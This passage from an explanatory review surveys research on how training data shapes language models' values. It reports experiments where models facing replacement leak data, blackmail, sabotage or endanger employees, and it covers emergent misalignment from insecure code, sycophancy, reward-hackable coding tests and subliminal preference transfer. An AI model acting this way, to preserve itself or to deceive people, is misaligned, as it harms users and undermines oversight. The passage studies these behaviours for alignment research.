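Some of the success may come from memorization. ETHICS and the Norm Bank came out years before these models were trained, so the test questions and their answers could be in the training data. The longer everyday items in ETHICS come from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and a web crawl may include both the post and the readers' verdicts. The "correct" labels are crowd workers' judgments, so a high score shows that a model can predict what those workers, many of them American, would say.

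A third test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, and the models had to affirm each right for each group. Base models failed in 12 percent of cases, chat models in 10 percent and ICM in 4 percent. But some of these failures could be accurate descriptions. For example, a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing what the North Korean government allows rather than what it should allow. All the models made fewer errors when the statements were worded to say that people "should have" a right.

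Labeling claims correctly also doesn't ensure that a model writes decently. Mistral-7B, which did so well on the everyday judgments, was one of six base models that Mendu and colleagues asked to continue snippets from web pages. When the opening was harmless, the finished passage was toxic 9.6 percent of the time on average. The researchers cut the snippets at points chosen to make toxic continuations more likely, so the rate for typical pages is probably lower. When the opening was toxic, the finished passage was toxic 76 percent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the label covered the opening as well as the continuation, but it means that the models seldom turned a toxic passage into something else, for instance by having someone object.

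### Tracing answers to training documents

Farid and colleagues tried to trace a model's moral answers to its training data. They took 26,382 English answers from OLMo-2-32B and used OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its output. More than 90 percent of the documents they retrieved came from the DCLM web crawl, and most of the rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia and post-training data. Pretraining accounted for 96.4 percent of the documents, post-training for 2.8 percent, and midtraining, a stage in between that uses a smaller, selected set of documents, for 0.8 percent.

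These figures are weak evidence that models learn about morality mainly in pretraining. The web crawl makes up most of OLMo-2's training data, so even phrases unrelated to morality would mostly match documents there. Showing that the crawl matters especially for moral answers would require comparing these matches with those for answers about an unrelated topic, such as gardening.

Text matching also can't show that a document caused an answer. Suppose a model writes that "honesty is important in any relationship", and the tool finds the same words on a dating advice page. The model may have learned the phrase from thousands of other pages, and would probably have given the same answer if it had been trained without that one. A story that did influence the answer might share no phrase with it, so the method is biased toward stated values. For example, a search for the words of an essay on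 honesty would not find the scene with the third plate.

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their matches don't establish causation. They found that only about 3.1 percent of the tokens in the English answers overlapped word for word with the retrieved text, and the overlap was nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers. They take this as a sign that the model generalizes from varied material instead of copying it. This seems right for long quotations, but low overlap doesn't rule out close paraphrase of a few explicit arguments.

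Even a perfect causal method couldn't show whether a model learned a norm from explicit moral language or from implied values if it reported only the source of the documents. The web crawl includes sermons, advice columns, recipes and stories, so tracing an answer to the crawl doesn't show which of these the model learned the norm from.

### Questions that contain moral words

The moral test questions have a similar limitation, because they require a verdict in evaluative vocabulary whatever kind of text the model learned from. Alizadeh and colleagues print an ETHICS item in which someone feeds a neighbor's dog expired meat, followed by the claim "What I did was clearly wrong." A Norm Bank item is the statement that it is polite to quit a job without notice.

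Questions that use moral vocabulary, such as whether it was wrong to feed a dog expired meat, can miss a model's knowledge of implied values, and a correct answer doesn't show how the model learned it. One model might answer correctly because it has read many statements that it is wrong to give animals spoiled food. Another might give the same answer after reading only stories in which a dog falls ill and the neighbors stop speaking to each other, along with enough other text to learn how people use the word "wrong". A third might have read the same stories without learning to use the word properly. It would fail the test, even though it could predict the neighbor's anger.

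A better test of implied values would avoid moral words in both the question and the answer. For example, researchers could give a base model the story about Tomas up to where his grandmother returns to the kitchen, and measure the probability the model assigns to her fetching the third plate. They could then replace his confession with a remark about the weather and measure again. If the probability were much lower, the model would have learned something about how people respond to honesty. Liga and colleagues went partway toward such a test with their prompts that omit "morally", but they still measured the models' answers with words such as "good" and "wrong".

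This kind of test would show more clearly what a model can infer from a story, but not where it learned to do so. A model could predict the third plate because it was trained on many family scenes, or because it was trained on essays about forgiveness and can apply them. Researchers have to control the training text to separate these explanations.

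## Experiments that train models on stated values or on behavior

One experiment that controls the training text is about cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote two versions of a Model Spec, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Both versions had the model prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie, but for different reasons. One based the preferences on a liking for affordable things, and the other on a liking for American things. The experiment had three steps:

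1. During midtraining, two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B each read computer-written documents that discussed one of the specs.
2. Both copies then trained on the same chats, in which an assistant expresses the cheese preferences.
3. The researchers tested both copies on subjects that have nothing to do with cheese.

The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transportation. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

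### What behavior leaves open

The chats couldn't have shown the model which value to adopt, because they fit a preference for cheap things, for American things, or just for cream cheese. Everyday text is often just as ambiguous. An employee who drives a stranded colleague home may be kind, may want a favor in return, or may be following company policy, and a thousand reports of such drives could fit all three explanations. A sentence stating the reason can resolve the ambiguity.

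More behavior can also settle the question if it fits one explanation better than the other. Dana told the office that she had been going in that direction anyway, which makes it less likely that she wanted a favor in return. Similarly, a chat in which the assistant chose an expensive American cheese over a cheap French one would have distinguished between the two values. A large corpus probably contains many more such cases than a small set of chats does.

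### Better conduct from AI agents

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, using tests in which a model works as a company's email agent. The model receives information that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They trained some models on documents about this spec before training them on example conversations, short chats quite unlike the tests.

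| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents had much less effect without the examples. They also mattered less when examples were plentiful. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and at 80,000 Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, provided the conversations included reasoning.

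Another comparison used three specs with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third divided them into more detailed rules. Both additions improved the models' conduct, but explanations were better at reducing how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with more detailed rules.

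### A few telling examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that documents about America might make a model more pro-American whether or not it later reads about cheese. To find out whether the documents changed what the model learned from the chats, they calculated:

interaction = (documents and chats − chats only) − (documents only − neither)

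Each term is the model's score for the value being tested. The result is zero if the documents have the same effect with and without the chats. Seven of the twelve results were above zero, one of them only marginally, and the other five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the model used in the original experiment, the result was 0.16 for America but −0.04 for affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and lacked some of the original materials, so their results don't clearly refute the original experiment. But stated reasons seem to influence what a model learns from ambiguous behavior only some of the time.

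The main experiment tested how much unambiguous behavior it takes to override stated reasons. The model's task was to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers first trained it on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow one of two principles. One is a charter that favors qualified crews that have had less work, and the other is to maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 of these examples, or 2 percent, with cases that clearly favored the principle not covered in the first stage of training.

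| Documents the model read | Follows them after ambiguous examples | Follows them after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% |
| About profit | 92% | 46% |

So 164 telling examples outweighed a huge number of documents. The model trained on documents about the charter now mostly hired the cheapest crew, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before. Asking the model only about its values would not have revealed the change in its hiring.

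The documents had a larger protective effect in the email agent tests. When 2 percent of the examples showed conduct contrary to the spec, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 31 percent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65 percent if it hadn't. But when 20 percent of the examples showed such conduct, even the model trained on the documents took harmful actions about 67 percent of the time.

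The charter experiment also compared documents that only describe a rule with a set that also shows someone applying it. The documents covered two of the charter's clauses that never came up in the later examples. Training on the full set raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those clauses from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's rate from 26 to 37 percent. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed a dispatcher applying the clauses with the same amount of general description, both models improved less. Stating a rule thus seems to work better alongside text that shows someone following it.

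### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, more directly compares training on actions with and without reasons. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could achieve its goal unethically but doesn't. The transcripts closely resembled the tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, but the training reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent.

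The researchers then generated new transcripts with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined the unethical option, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

A smaller set of conversations did equally well, even though the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. It used 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the dilemmas in which the assistant itself had to act. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

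The results suggest that models learn more from examples of good conduct when the examples include reasons. But the instructions and rewriting probably improved the replies in other ways, for example by making the assistant more careful to consider alternatives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stated reasons from the effect of better examples.

### Documents about AI in pretraining

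These experiments all began with models already trained on a vast corpus. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The corpora differed only in their material about AI. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one corpus. To two others, they added computer-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

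The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each described a dilemma for an AI, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself, and offered one good action and one bad one. The added documents covered situations from the questions that came from articles, but not from those that came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Bad actions, situations in the documents | Bad actions, other situations |
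|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45 percent suggests that the ordinary model had little preference. The documents about well-behaved AI gave it a strong preference, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Many of the documents also explain why the AI rejected the bad action, so they combine conduct with stated reasons.

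Much of the effect survived post-training, which used example answers and then pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad conduct more easily if the model has seen examples of it early on.

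This is strong evidence that pretraining text can influence a model's behavior, but the influential documents were about AI systems facing the same kinds of dilemmas as the tests. The amount of training text about how people treat customers, children or neighbors did not vary between models. The documents also made little difference to ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness. Their effect on a model's values in general may therefore be quite narrow.

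### OpenAI's weaker result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained on some of the same documents. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained in reasoning.

On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same. However, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail test and worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being than the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Average scores didn't differ significantly among the three copies on tests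 in which the model worked as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An untrained model with 6.9 billion parameters | A pretrained model about the size of o4-mini |
| Added documents | About 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | About 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in |
| Later training | Example answers and preference pairs, including safety examples | Example answers and rewards for math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
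| Tests | Questions with two possible actions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The number of documents probably doesn't explain the difference. When Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of documents at the end of base training, the model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when documents appeared throughout.

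The tests seem to matter more, since OpenAI found the expected order on questions that closely resembled the documents. The larger model also started with much higher scores on those questions, which left less room for improvement. Training in reasoning may have weakened the effect further.

Another possible reason is that OpenAI's model never saw examples of an assistant acting on what the documents described. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents reduced misconduct by far the most when such examples followed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach the model to avoid harm. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that documents alone don't reliably improve conduct, but weaker evidence against combining them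 with examples.

On most of the chat tests, both model copies trained on the documents about AI did better than the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment made the subject more salient to the model. If so, whether the AI in a document behaves well or badly may matter less than expected.

### Fiction about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. They took public-domain novels and added AI characters who set a good example, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. This produced 5,219 texts totaling about 881 million tokens. Another 28,872 stories featured a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol. Models trained on either kind of fiction during midtraining did much worse on the dilemmas than models trained on the targeted documents.

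The fiction may have taught less because most of each story is about plot, scenery and other characters, and because its situations were less like the test questions. When the researchers told a model that it was the character with the special symbol, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. They take this as some evidence that stories can shape a particular role. But they had also removed most other discussion of AI from that model's training text, and this alone had reduced bad choices considerably in their main experiment.

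Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories. They added about 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, to other documents about Claude's constitution. This reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In a larger test, documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

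These stories narrate what the AI character thinks and feels, including why it acts as it does. In the story about the third plate, by contrast, the grandmother never explains herself. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether this narration is necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would do. Comparing the same stories with and without the narrated reasons would help answer this.

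### Insecure code

Training data can change a model's conduct even if it contains no discussion of values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the users hadn't asked for security flaws and the assistant didn't warn them. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that it gave bad answers to 20 percent of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

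A reader could infer from these chats that the assistant doesn't care what happens to the person who runs its code, because it provides dangerous code without warning the user. Betley and colleagues tested whether this implied value mattered by training models on chats in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), these models still wrote insecure code about as often, but they didn't become broadly misaligned in standard tests. The code was equally unsafe in both sets of chats, but writing it wronged the user only in the first. This is probably the clearest evidence that models can learn from an implied value and not just from the surface of the text.

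The educational request doesn't remove the problem entirely. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational chats gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained similar cues. One such cue in *Inoculation Prompting* was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The model seems to have learned to behave badly in a particular setting.

The shift is also hard to detect from the text. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, researchers trained a model on buggy code, which weakened some of its safety-related values, and tried to predict this change from the data. A method based on the meaning of the text failed because it picked up only harmless programming requests. A method based on the model's internal numbers had moderate success. A moral dictionary would presumably do no better than the first method.

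### Characters from pretraining

Many researchers think that training on insecure code has such broad effects because models have already learned what sort of person would write it. According to this account, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes, models learn to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Secretly insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model toward that character.

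In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found patterns in GPT-4o's internal numbers that correspond to such characters. One, which they call a toxic persona, had the strongest influence on whether a model became misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a search through a million web documents for text that activates similar patterns in four other models. The search turned up recurring narratives about villains, domination and harmful agency.

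If this account is right, models use characters learned from stories to interpret conduct that nobody comments on. That would support the earlier reply that a model can interpret Dana's drive using norms it learned elsewhere. But the million documents came from a stand-in for the models' training data, which their developers haven't disclosed. A document can also activate a pattern without having helped to create it.

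*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. Blocking one group of internal directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the first group also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. The directions also came from a single model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that they originated in pretraining. Some of the moral directions that Yu and colleagues found did originate there.

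Researchers disagree about how large and durable the effect is. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave after 10,000 such examples if a question contained code-related cues. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length largely explained a seemingly instant recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that why the generalization is so broad is still contested, and cites evidence that measured rates depend on which judge scores the answers.

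### Values that spread together

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight models to favor replies that expressed a chosen value, such as honesty or empathy, over replies to the same message that did not. They did this for 15 values. Training on one value often increased the expression of related values, and sometimes of contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the 15 made them more validating and sycophantic.

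Readers can easily miss implied values. A language model chose the replies for each value, and three people checked 100 of them per value. In 46 percent of cases, they disagreed about whether any value was present. They confirmed violence in 99 percent of the replies chosen for it, but empathy in only 38 percent. Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure for empathy to people expecting it from every assistant and noticing it only when the assistant makes a special effort. The language model may also have chosen some of the unconfirmed replies by mistake. But if readers overlook the values they expect, a count of implied values will tend to miss the most common ones.

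### Preferences hidden in numbers

A change in a model's values doesn't always mean that its training data implied those values. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
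3. A program discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes says it is the cat.

No competent reader could infer a love of cats from "412, 533, 654", so the lists don't imply a value in the sense used here, even though training on them changes what the student says it likes. A similar effect could mislead researchers who train a model on refund chats written by a polite AI. If the model became more polite, it might have learned from the apologies or from statistical traces of the AI that wrote the chats.

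Comparing text from different sources would help, because the effect seems to depend on how closely the models are related. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a student can also pick up a hidden preference from the scores another model gives its answers. They detected no transfer when the scoring model had a different base model from the student's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related preferences can transfer too, so that a teacher's favorite color can make a student more likely to name similar colors.

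Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They found it when they trained student models with LoRA, which leaves a model's internal numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the numbers, as pretraining does. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test with a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers when these instructions matched the ones from training, but in at most 19.9 percent when the instructions introduced the model as ChatGPT. Subliminal learning is therefore poor evidence about what models learn from a corpus written mostly by people.

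### Narrow data and broad corpora

The insecure code is also very different from a pretraining corpus. In every example, the same character, the assistant, does the same kind of harm, and the researchers then test that character. A corpus has millions of authors who behave in different ways, so a model has to learn which sort of person does what, and in which setting, to predict them all.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of training data that is only partly harmful. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When a fifth of the recipes were for poisoned fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip.

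The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. When insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1 percent of standard questions. The rate was 43.3 percent when they asked it to format its answers like code.

A varied corpus may therefore teach a model that certain conduct belongs in certain settings, instead of giving it good or bad values in general. If so, the villains and scammers in the corpus are less worrying, but the consideration for others that a model learns from recipes and refund chats might not carry over to other settings either. However, these experiments tested only harmful conduct and used far less data than pretraining does.

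### The missing pretraining experiment

None of these experiments changed the amount of ordinary human fiction, dialogue or moral argument in a model's pretraining data. The novels with added AI characters come closest, but they were meant to teach the model about AI. A study that removes human stories from a corpus and then measures the model's values may exist, but it isn't among the work these researchers most visibly build on.

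Such a study could pretrain four models on corpora of equal size: one complete, one without explicit moral discussion, one without stories and everyday exchanges, and one without either. After identical post-training, researchers could compare how the models treat users and give them tests that contain no moral words, such as whether the grandmother fetches the third plate. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip for each model, so four models of that size would take about 80,000.

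These experiments would be hard to interpret as well as expensive. Removing stories from the training data would also remove many of the moral judgments that characters and narrators state. A model that had never read a conversation might treat users badly just because it couldn't follow what they wanted, so researchers would need to check that the models understood people about equally well before attributing any difference to values.

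Adding text would be easier. Researchers could write many pairs of stories with the same events, such as a shop assistant admitting a mistake that no customer had noticed. In one version the narrator would call this honest, and in the other only the customers' reactions would show approval. Researchers could then train two copies of a base model, one on each set, during midtraining, which takes much less compute than pretraining. If the copies then differed in how readily they admitted their own mistakes, the cause would almost certainly be the way the stories conveyed the value.
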